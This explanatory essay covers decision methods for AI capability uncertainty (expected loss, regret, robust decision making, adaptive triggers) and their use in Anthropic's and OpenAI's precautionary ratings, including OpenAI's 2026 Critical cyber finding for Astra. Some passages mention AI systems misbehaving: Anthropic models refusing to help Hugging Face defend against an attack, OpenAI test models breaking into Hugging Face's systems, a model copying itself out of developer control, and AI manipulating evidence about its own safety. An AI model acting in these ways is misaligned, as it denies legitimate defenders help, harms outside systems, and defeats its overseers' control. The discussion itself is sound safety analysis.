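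The last method is to give conditional forecasts without saying how likely each scenario is, as the IPCC does for emissions. This works well when the unknown is someone's choice, because the person deciding can see what each option leads to. It also works when experts agree on what would follow if the answer were yes but disagree on whether it is. But when the unknown is a matter of chance, this method leaves out what the evaluators know about the answer and makes an unlikely scenario look as probable as a likely one. In that case, the author should at least say which scenario is more likely.

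An author can assign probabilities to some questions in a report and not to others. In the invented example, extra safeguards would cut the risk in the "yes" branch from 5% to 1%. Whether the capability is present is a question of chance, so the evaluator can give it a probability range of 10% to 40%. The developer chooses whether to adopt the safeguards, so the report lists each option on its own line without saying how likely the developer is to choose it.

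| The developer's choice | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Present safeguards | 0.59% to 2.06% |
| Extra safeguards | 0.19% to 0.46% |

The highest figure with the extra safeguards is below the lowest figure without them. If one board member thinks there is a 10% chance that the capability is present and another thinks the chance is 40%, both can see that the safeguards would cut the risk by at least two-thirds. They may still disagree about whether the reduction is worth the cost, because it is 0.4 percentage points by the first member's estimate and 1.6 by the second's.

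## How can a decision be made before the indicator is known?

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability still has to decide what to do with the model, and putting off the decision delays its release. Suppose the developer in the running example can release the model, release it with restrictions such as checks on who may use it, or delay the release. A "yes" means that the model has the capability.

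| Option | Loss if yes | Loss if no |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0 |
| Release with restrictions | 30 | 10 |
| Delay | 15 | 25 |

The losses are invented, and they measure harm to the public and forgone benefits on one scale. A model with the capability might never cause a disaster, so the loss of 100 is an average over the possible outcomes. The loss from delay is larger if the model lacks the capability, because the developer is then withholding a harmless model.

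Delay is best if the answer is yes, and release is best if it is no. Restricted release is not best in either case, but most methods of deciding under uncertainty lead to it.

### Expected loss and the break-even probability

The expected loss of an option is its loss in each branch multiplied by the probability of that branch, added up. With a 20% chance of a yes, the three options score

- release: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20
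- release with restrictions: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14
- delay: 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 25 = 23

At a probability of 20%, restricted release has the lowest expected loss, but the evaluator may be unable to defend that figure. The developer can instead ask what probability would change the decision. If p is the chance of a yes, the expected losses are 100p for release, 10 + 20p for restricted release and 25 − 10p for delay. Release and restricted release are equally good when 100p = 10 + 20p, which gives p = 12.5%, and restricted release and delay are equally good when 10 + 20p = 25 − 10p, which gives p = 50%. Restricted release is best between these break-even probabilities, so a board member who believes 15% and another who believes 45% can both vote for it.

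The lower end of the evaluator's range in the previous section (10% to 40%) falls just outside these limits. At 10%, full release is better than restricted release by only 2 units (10 against 12). At 40%, full release is worse by 22 units (40 against 18). A board member who believes the figure is 10% therefore gives up little by agreeing to the restrictions.

The break-even points depend on the losses, which people may also dispute. If releasing a model with the capability would cause a loss of 300 instead of 100, restricting beats full release at any probability above 3.6%. If the loss would be 50, restricting is better only above 33%. A company that counts only the harm it would have to pay for might use 50, while a regulator who counts the harm to everyone might use 300. They would disagree about what to do at a probability of 20%, even if both did the arithmetic correctly. Anyone who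 reports a break-even probability should therefore state whose losses it includes.

### Minimax regret

Some decision rules need no probabilities. The simplest is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case losses are 100 for release, 30 for restricted release and 25 for delay, so a developer following this rule would delay.

Minimax regret compares an option's loss in each branch with the smallest loss available in that branch. The difference is the option's regret. If the answer is yes, the smallest available loss is 15, so full release has a regret of 85. If the answer is no, the smallest available loss is zero.

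| Option | Regret if yes | Regret if no | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Release with restrictions | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Delay | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The developer then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is restricted release.

Even without probabilities, somebody has to use judgement to choose between two rules that give different answers. Leaving out probabilities can also mean ignoring useful evidence. Suppose weeks of testing had reduced the estimated chance of a yes to 1%. Full release would have an expected loss of 1 and restricted release 10.2, but a developer using minimax regret would still restrict the model. Minimax regret makes most sense when nobody can estimate even roughly how likely a yes is.

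### What is it worth to find out first?

McCaslin and colleagues measured how much an indicator would improve a forecast. For a decision, the value of information is how much knowing the answer would reduce the expected loss. If the developer could learn the answer before acting, it would delay after a yes and release after a no. Its expected loss would be 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, compared with 14 for the best choice without the answer, a reduction of 11 units before counting any loss from waiting. If waiting adds 4 units of loss, finding out first still reduces the expected loss by 7. If waiting adds more than 11, the developer should decide now.

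This value depends less on the disputed probability than one might expect. It is 8.5 if the chance of a yes is 10% and 12 if the chance is 40%.

Real tests make mistakes, which reduces their value quickly. The table assumes a 20% chance of a yes before the test.

| Test | Share of dangerous models it catches | False alarms among harmless models | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 11.0 |
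| Good | 80% | 10% | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Weak | 50% | 10% | 13.5 | 0.5 |

With the good test, an alarm raises the chance of a yes to 67%, and the developer delays. A clear result lowers it to 5%, and the developer releases. With the weak test, a clear result still leaves a 12.2% chance, just below the 12.5% break-even point, so releasing is barely better than restricting. If neither result could move the probability past a break-even point, the test would have no value for this decision, even if researchers learned a lot about the model from it.

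The developer can also act while the test is running. Suppose the losses build up evenly over a year, a perfect test takes two months, and the developer can withdraw the model at any time. If it restricts the model during the test and then acts on the result, its expected loss is 4.8. If it delays the release during the test instead, its expected loss is 6.3. Both are much lower than the expected loss of 14 from keeping the restrictions all year without testing.

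This depends heavily on the developer being able to withdraw the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, it can't take them back, and it can't undo harm that has already happened. The original table treats each option as final, so it undervalues options that let the developer change its decision later.

### Robust Decision Making

Two branches and three options fit on a page, but most policies depend on many unknowns at once. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method for such cases that RAND calls Robust Decision Making. The analysts start with a plan instead of a prediction and look for the futures in which the plan would fail. They work in a cycle:

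1. The decision-makers define their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and record how each option performs.
3. They search the results statistically for the few conditions that separate success from failure.
4. The decision-makers revise the options to deal with those conditions, weigh the trade-offs and, if necessary, start again.

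The model doesn't have to predict the future accurately. Its job is to work out what would follow from each set of assumptions.

In one application, RAND tested the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. The plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 cases, each with its own assumptions about the climate, the economy and how well the agency would carry out the plan. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

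The analysts had varied six factors, and costs were high when three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan should still do reasonably well.

RAND then kept the plan's early actions but added a rule that every five years the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand, and act if the gap had passed a set limit. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this adaptive plan with extra early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Most of the improvement therefore came from the commitment to check and respond. But these results come from a model, which assumes that the managers will act when the gap passes the limit.

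RAND also used the method on a question that depended on other people's choices. In 2007 Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied that payment from zero to 100% of the losses. Lempert and colleagues report that at almost any level above zero, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee.

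A small version for the AI example varies the chance of a "yes" and how well the restrictions work. In the "yes" branch, the loss from restricted release is 30 if the restrictions hold, as before, 45 if some users get round them, and 60 if many do. Each cell gives an expected loss.

| Chance of a yes | Restricted, restrictions hold | Restricted, some get round them | Restricted, many get round them | Release | Delay |
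|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 13.5 | 15 | 10 | 24 |
| 20% | 14 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| 40% | 18 | 24 | 30 | 40 | 21 |

Suppose the developer treats an expected loss above 22 as a failure. Restricted release succeeds in seven of the nine cases, full release in six and delay in three. Both failures of restricted release combine a 40% chance of a yes with restrictions that people can get round. The developer could revise this option by paying outsiders to try to break the restrictions and committing to withdraw the model if they succeed while evidence for the capability is growing.

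### Is "good enough" a sound rule?

Advocates of Robust Decision Making often recommend "robust satisficing". To satisfice is to accept an outcome that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose that people facing severe uncertainty should first ask what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

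*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) challenges this advice, partly out of concern that it relies on hidden probabilities. To say that an option succeeds in "more" futures, an analyst has to measure how many futures there are. Counting the nine cases above gives each the same weight, as if they were equally likely. If the developer replaces the 10% row with one for 50%, delay succeeds in six cases and restricted release in five, so the winner changes although nobody has learned anything about the model. Equal weights on 10%, 20% and 40% also imply a single overall probability of about 23%, the kind of figure the method was supposed to do without.

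Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one of the candidate figures were correct. When evidence is vague, the most reasonable opinion may be the whole range from 10% to 40%, with no single correct figure within it. In that case, counting the figures that favour an option measures how widely the evidence supports it, not how likely it is to succeed.

They aren't sure this will persuade people, partly because the method's own advocates often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were correct values to find. The reply also fails when analysts count possible states of the world, because exactly one of those will turn out to be real. In the AI example, the reply might justify counting the rows of the table but not the possible outcomes of the restrictions, since people will either get round them or not.

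The objection applies to some results more than others. The fall from 120 failures to 25 depends on which 200 cases RAND included, so 120 out of 200 does not mean a 60% chance of failure. But the finding that three conditions together would make the water plan fail doesn't depend on how often they occur in the sample. A risk report that uses the method should put the conditions for failure ahead of the success rate.

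The other challenge is to justify satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough option. The economist Herbert Simon recommended it as a way to stop searching, as when someone buys the first suitable house instead of viewing more. That reason doesn't apply to an analyst who compares policies side by side, because the analyst has already found them. Someone who accepts any good-enough policy might even choose one that is worse than another in every future.

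An easy answer is to make "good enough" a minimum requirement and choose on other grounds among the options that meet it. Mogensen and Thorstad also give a more positive reason, from voting theory, for judging options by whether they are good enough. They treat each plausible set of probabilities as a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax wins with 40% of the vote. This happens less easily when people can vote for every option they find acceptable, and the "good enough" test works the same way. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting systems may do better still without a standard of acceptability, and they consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule.

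Someone also has to set the standard for an acceptable expected loss. If the standard is 18, restricted release qualifies when the chance of a yes is at most 40%, and delay qualifies when it is at least 70%. If the standard is 22, restricted release qualifies up to 60% and delay from 30% upwards. Restricted release therefore qualifies over the wider range of probabilities under the first standard, but delay does under the second. A developer could get the result it wanted by adjusting the standard, so it should set the standard before it sees how the options score.

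### Regret depends on the list of options

RAND's researchers often define a "good enough" option as one with small regret. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the researchers argue that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives. But regret depends on which options are being compared, so adding another option can change the ranking.

Suppose an adviser adds a fourth option, deleting the model, with a loss of zero if the answer is yes and 60 if it is no. The lowest available loss if the answer is yes then falls from 15 to zero, so every other option's regret in that case rises by 15.

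| Option | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 85 | 100 |
| Release with restrictions | 15 | 30 |
| Delay | 25 | 25 |
| Delete the model | not listed | 60 |

The developer now chooses delay instead of restricted release, although nobody wants to delete the model and the original options have the same losses and expected losses as before.

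Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard for this reason. For example, a board might reject any option that could lose more than 50 in either branch. This standard rules out full release but allows restricted release and delay, whether or not deletion is an option. They add that a fixed standard suits catastrophic risks better, because regret would be zero for every option if all of them led to the same disaster.

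Neither philosophical argument shows that people who use these methods make better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are too new to have a track record on long-term policy. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, likewise says that the method's effectiveness still needs more extensive evaluation.

### How early must a trigger fire?

The Californian water plan did much better once it included a rule for changing course. An adaptive pathway is a plan built from such rules. It lists a sequence of possible actions and the observations that would lead people to move from one to the next. Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal flooding this century, is a well-documented example.

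Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how the planners set the timing. They choose an indicator, such as the sea level at Southend, and find the value at which the defences will need improving. They list the possible improvements and estimate each one's lead time, which is how long it takes to plan and build. They then project when the indicator will reach the critical value and count back:

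latest date to decide = earliest plausible date of need − lead time

The planners use an early date instead of their best estimate because the sea may rise faster than they expect. The trigger for an action also has to come before the water reaches the critical level, by at least the time the action takes, which may be decades for a new barrier.

The Thames Barrier closes to keep storm tides out of London. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the barrier will stop giving the required protection in about 2070. The agency has seven options, including upgrading the barrier and building a new one downstream. It must choose by 2040, about 30 years before the current protection becomes inadequate.

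The latest date to decide can change even if the danger doesn't. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that a review brought the choice forward from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. New evidence about the danger changed another deadline. The Thames Barrier needs regular maintenance, so it can close no more than about 50 times a year on average. Raising the river walls upstream lets the barrier stay open for higher tides, so it closes less often. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* reports that new modelling of closures helped to move the deadline for the first wall raising from 2065 to 2050. The limit had also fallen from the 70 closures a year that planners used in 2008.

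The Environment Agency ties its actions to sea level, so when the deadlines move, the required heights of the flood defences stay the same and the agency doesn't have to redesign the plan. It checks indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

To keep all seven options open, the agency needs rights to land for each until it chooses, in an area where demand for land is very high.

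### Triggers for a faster indicator

AI capabilities can change much faster than the sea level. If an indicator doubles at regular intervals, the trigger has to be a fraction of the critical value:

trigger = critical value ÷ 2^((lead time + measurement delay) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a developer wants stronger security in place before its models can complete 160-hour tasks, and the security takes 12 months to build (both figures are invented).

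| Doubling time | Lead time | Measurement delay | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | None | 20 hours |
| 3 months | 12 months | None | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 12 months | 3 months | 5 hours |

With the faster doubling and a three-month delay, the developer has to start when its latest measurement is only 5 hours, 1/32 of the task length it is worried about. By the time that measurement appears, its models can manage 10-hour tasks. A trigger at 100 hours would come far too late, even though it would look cautious. The lagging indicators that Anthropic described to investors create the same problem.

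Early triggers cause more false alarms, since progress may slow before the indicator reaches the critical value. The developer can limit the cost by starting with cheap steps. At 5 hours it might design the security system and order equipment that takes a long time to deliver, and at 10 hours decide whether to build the rest. It can wait until 10 hours to make that decision only if the early work has shortened the remaining lead time.

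Some dangers give no useful early sign. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, warns that governments and companies have reasons to keep important information secret for as long as possible. A signal to prepare may then come only when it is already time to react. In that case, people have to prepare without waiting for a signal and accept that they will never need most of their preparations.

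### Use in AI policy so far

Few people have applied these methods to AI policy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to borrow adaptive management from climate and environmental policy. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues for rules that would work in several AI futures. Both argue for the general approach, but neither is a worked analysis like the one for the Californian water agency. The LessWrong post, also from 2026, proposes generating tens of thousands of AI futures by computer and testing policies against them. Its author did not know of anyone doing this for AI governance.

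The post's view that there is no major technical hurdle seems optimistic. Water planners could calculate how rainfall affects supply and how supply affects cost, but there is no accepted model of how a rule about AI changes what companies build and how much harm results. Analysts could instead run several rival models to see whether a policy works only if a particular one is right. But if all the models left out the same factor, running them thousands of times would not reveal it.

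The closest practical equivalent is the stress testing that GO-Science recommends. But with only five scenarios and no computer model, officials can't search for dangerous combinations that the scenario writers didn't think of.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the idea to decisions that involve several organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have triggers for stronger safeguards, but these mostly concern one company's own models and one type of hazard at a time. They don't cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Companies and governments might not discuss their plans with each other until a crisis.

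Uncertainty about a threshold can also discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know the exact threshold for danger, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each expected the others to contribute less.

The paper proposes a public registry of "if-then" plans. An authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They wouldn't have to agree on how likely any scenario was. The authority could look for gaps and conflicts in the plans before a crisis.

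Companies have reasons to resist setting precise triggers, which limit their freedom and may reveal their priorities to competitors. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and requiring companies to post bonds that they lose if they fail to act when their trigger fires. Such a bond works only if someone outside the company can tell that the trigger has fired, so a trigger based on private test results would need an independent evaluator with access to those results.

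## What did OpenAI do when it could not rule out a critical capability?

A trigger is hard to act on when nobody can tell whether it has been met, so since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have treated a model as dangerous when their tests can't rule out the danger. OpenAI did this with its model Astra in August 2026, and 25 days later it concluded that Astra had the capability OpenAI had been unable to rule out.

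### The rule and its first uses

A developer that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may release it while the tests are still running. Anthropic's policy therefore required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it, as Anthropic explained in May 2025.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under this rule. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) observes that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold.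 Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters that block a narrow range of answers about biological weapons, and with more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. It said it might return to its ordinary safeguards if further testing showed they were enough.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. On one biology test, the model got four questions out of ten right, compared with 1.5 for an earlier model, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, could not say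 for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the safeguards. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating and explained it in almost the same words.

### Did later evidence settle the 2025 cases?

The best evidence so far comes from a randomized trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of the time, including the Opus 4 series, without safety filters. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

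This doesn't show that AI was no help, because the trial had only nine successes, far fewer than the researchers had expected, and could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, because a more skilled user, or one with better tools, might get more out of the same models.

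Novices with AI did much better in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested them on a computer. They got over 17% of the answers right, against about 5% for novices without AI. The two results are compatible, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. METR (2026) points out that one of OpenAI's models had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial was meant to show how much such scores mean in practice.

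Neither 2025 case has been settled. In February 2026 Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. In September 2026 OpenAI was still rating its models High in biology as a precaution.

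### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that reaches the High threshold could make existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also protect against it during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

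In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI is concerned that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems. The model might also attack OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the danger begins before release.

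The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. If a model only might be Critical, the requirement is less definite. OpenAI must start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, but the framework doesn't give a probability for "likely". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

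### From "cannot rule out" to "yes"

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of them, but OpenAI was already tightening its security when it got the first worrying results for Astra.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI had also told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing down one of its own models over cybersecurity.

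OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It gave more detail on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and again on 1 September. The table refers to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Astra work that did not meet the stricter security rules | Paused from 7 August, much of it still paused on 18 August |
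| Astra training and tests that met the rules | Continued, with more monitoring |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks, then resumed on a smaller scale |
| The largest planned training run | On hold until 28 August |

The finding about Astra did not cause all of these actions. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. The finding led more directly to the pause in the first row and to a rule that OpenAI must monitor Astra whenever it uses software tools, not only during training and tests.

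On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, a rating it had never given a model before. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have learned about some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that became public later. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

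The most direct evidence came from laboratory trials on real software. OpenAI's specialists told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. It found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks, each in less than two days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its first successful attack on the browser was against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, so the specialists had it try again on the official version, where it also succeeded.

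The evidence from outside OpenAI was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". The threshold also refers to "many" critical systems, which is open to interpretation. OpenAI's "yes" was therefore partly a judgement about wording, and it chose the more cautious reading.

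OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, a few weeks later than planned. The public version refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in a set of tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers had full access to its cybersecurity abilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, although monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on.

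Cybersecurity was much quicker to settle than biology because the test could closely resemble the real danger. A specialist can have a model attack real software in an isolated test environment and see within days whether the attack works. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so researchers study harmless substitutes and need months to see what beginners can do.

### How good was the August notice?

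The notice of 7 August was prompt and clear about what OpenAI was doing, but it left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the risk.

| Information | 7 August | By 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Both conditions in full | The same |
| OpenAI's actions | Stricter security, partial pause, monitoring | The same, with limits on access |
| Test results | None | Scores and descriptions of the main trials |
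| Probability that Astra was Critical | None | OpenAI had concluded that it was |
| What would settle the question | Not stated | Explained after the event |
| What would follow from a "no" | Not stated | Did not arise |

"Cannot rule out" could describe a 5% chance or a 90% chance. A bank deciding whether to hurry its software repairs might act differently in those two cases. A rough range would have helped it decide, even if OpenAI's experts disagreed about the exact number.

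OpenAI had reasons to say little, since its results were only a few days old and details of unrepaired flaws could have helped attackers. But the system card later gave scores without naming the products, so OpenAI could have published some figures safely. The update of 18 August, eleven days after the notice, described the new security measures at length but still gave no odds, scores or test that would settle the question.

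OpenAI could have published a fuller notice without making it much longer. It could have put the chance that Astra was Critical at, say, 50% to 80%, and announced that its specialists would test Astra against two well-defended targets by the end of August. If Astra broke into both without help, OpenAI would rate it Critical. If it failed at both and outside testers also failed to get it past strong defences, OpenAI would go back to the safeguards for a High model. These numbers and criteria are invented, but a commitment like this would have let readers check the verdict against a standard fixed in advance and know what to expect if Astra was found not to be Critical. Anthropic had at least addressed that possibility in 2025, when it said that it might withdraw the extra protections for Opus 4.

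### What does precaution cost?

OpenAI delayed Astra's release by a few weeks, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Since Astra turned out to be Critical, the delay and expense seem justified. If it had not been Critical, OpenAI would have held back a useful model for little benefit.

Restricting a model also hinders some people who are trying to prevent harm, whether or not the model is dangerous. Forlini reports that when Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the July attack, the models refused to help, and the company used an open Chinese model instead. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra will also block some legitimate defensive work.

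Competitors may also gain from a pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, but dropped the commitment in February 2026. According to Axios, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. That argument is weaker against a short, partial pause like OpenAI's, and weaker still against narrow filters. Anthropic found that it could implement its biology safeguards at a reasonable cost. Restrictions that sacrifice little have a low break-even probability, so they can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely.

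The burden of precautions grows, however, the longer a developer can't rule out the capability. One successful attack in a laboratory can show that a model has a capability, but repeated failures can't rule it out, because someone with better tools or instructions might succeed. For this reason OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Precautions are therefore easier to start than to end. In February 2026, nine months after introducing the Opus 4 protections, Anthropic was still working to improve them. A developer could limit this problem by setting a date for reviewing each precaution and stating what evidence would justify lifting it.

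### Who decides, and does the phrase mean anything?

OpenAI tested Astra, rated it, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. It had a commercial interest in all of this because it wants to sell Astra to companies that defend against hackers. A warning that a model may be dangerously capable can also serve as advertising.

OpenAI's verdict on the capability is fairly credible, because it announced a delay to its own product and chose the higher rating although Irregular's results offered some grounds for a lower one. Its verdict on the safeguards deserves more scrutiny, because that verdict allowed the release two days after OpenAI announced the Critical rating. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that they do. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that, without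 a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of that product's July 2025 release, argued that outsiders could almost never disprove a claim that OpenAI had met its security standard.

The partial pause raises the same difficulty. OpenAI had to judge for itself whether its framework's instruction to halt development applied to a model that only might be Critical, and whether the security rules of 7 August met the required standard. If the instruction applied and the rules fell short, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra. Outsiders can't tell from what it published whether its interpretation was right. In 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*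 (2026). Outside testers can partly address this problem, and the law now gives regulators a role, but in August OpenAI made the decisions.

Critics can also correctly object that "cannot rule out," taken literally, applies to almost any model, because a lower bound never rules anything out. In practice, both companies have used the phrase more selectively. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, had not come close to the threshold, and left it under ordinary safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity but not in biology, where it scored below the warning level on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for that threshold.

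The phrase "cannot rule out" is becoming less informative in biology, where OpenAI has used the same precautionary rating for ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Astra. It also does little to persuade others, as Anthropic found when its uncertainty was enough to justify its own safeguards but made a weak case for action by other companies and governments. A developer could make the phrase more useful by giving it a minimum probability. For example, it could mean "we think the chance is above 5%", which is a specific claim that could be wrong.

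## What can a risk report say when its tests have stopped measuring?

A test can help rule a capability in or out only if dangerous and harmless models would score differently on it. By February 2026, Anthropic had few such tests left for AI research. On 10 February, the company acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its first full risk report, published later that month, relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

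### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic introduced risk reports in version 3 of its scaling policy, which took effect on 24 February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires one every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic has released, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks.

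The policy does not require Anthropic to estimate how much risk there would be if it has misjudged whether a threshold has been crossed. It does describe what should happen once one has been. For example, once AI can automate research, a developer should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. A reader can therefore find out which safeguards Anthropic would want in that situation, but not how dangerous it thinks the situation would be.

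The rule on outside review has a similar gap. Anthropic must have an outsider review the report if the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and if the public version leaves out important information. The rule doesn't apply while the company is unsure about the threshold, which is when an outside opinion would be most useful. Anthropic has invited reviews anyway, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to demand one.

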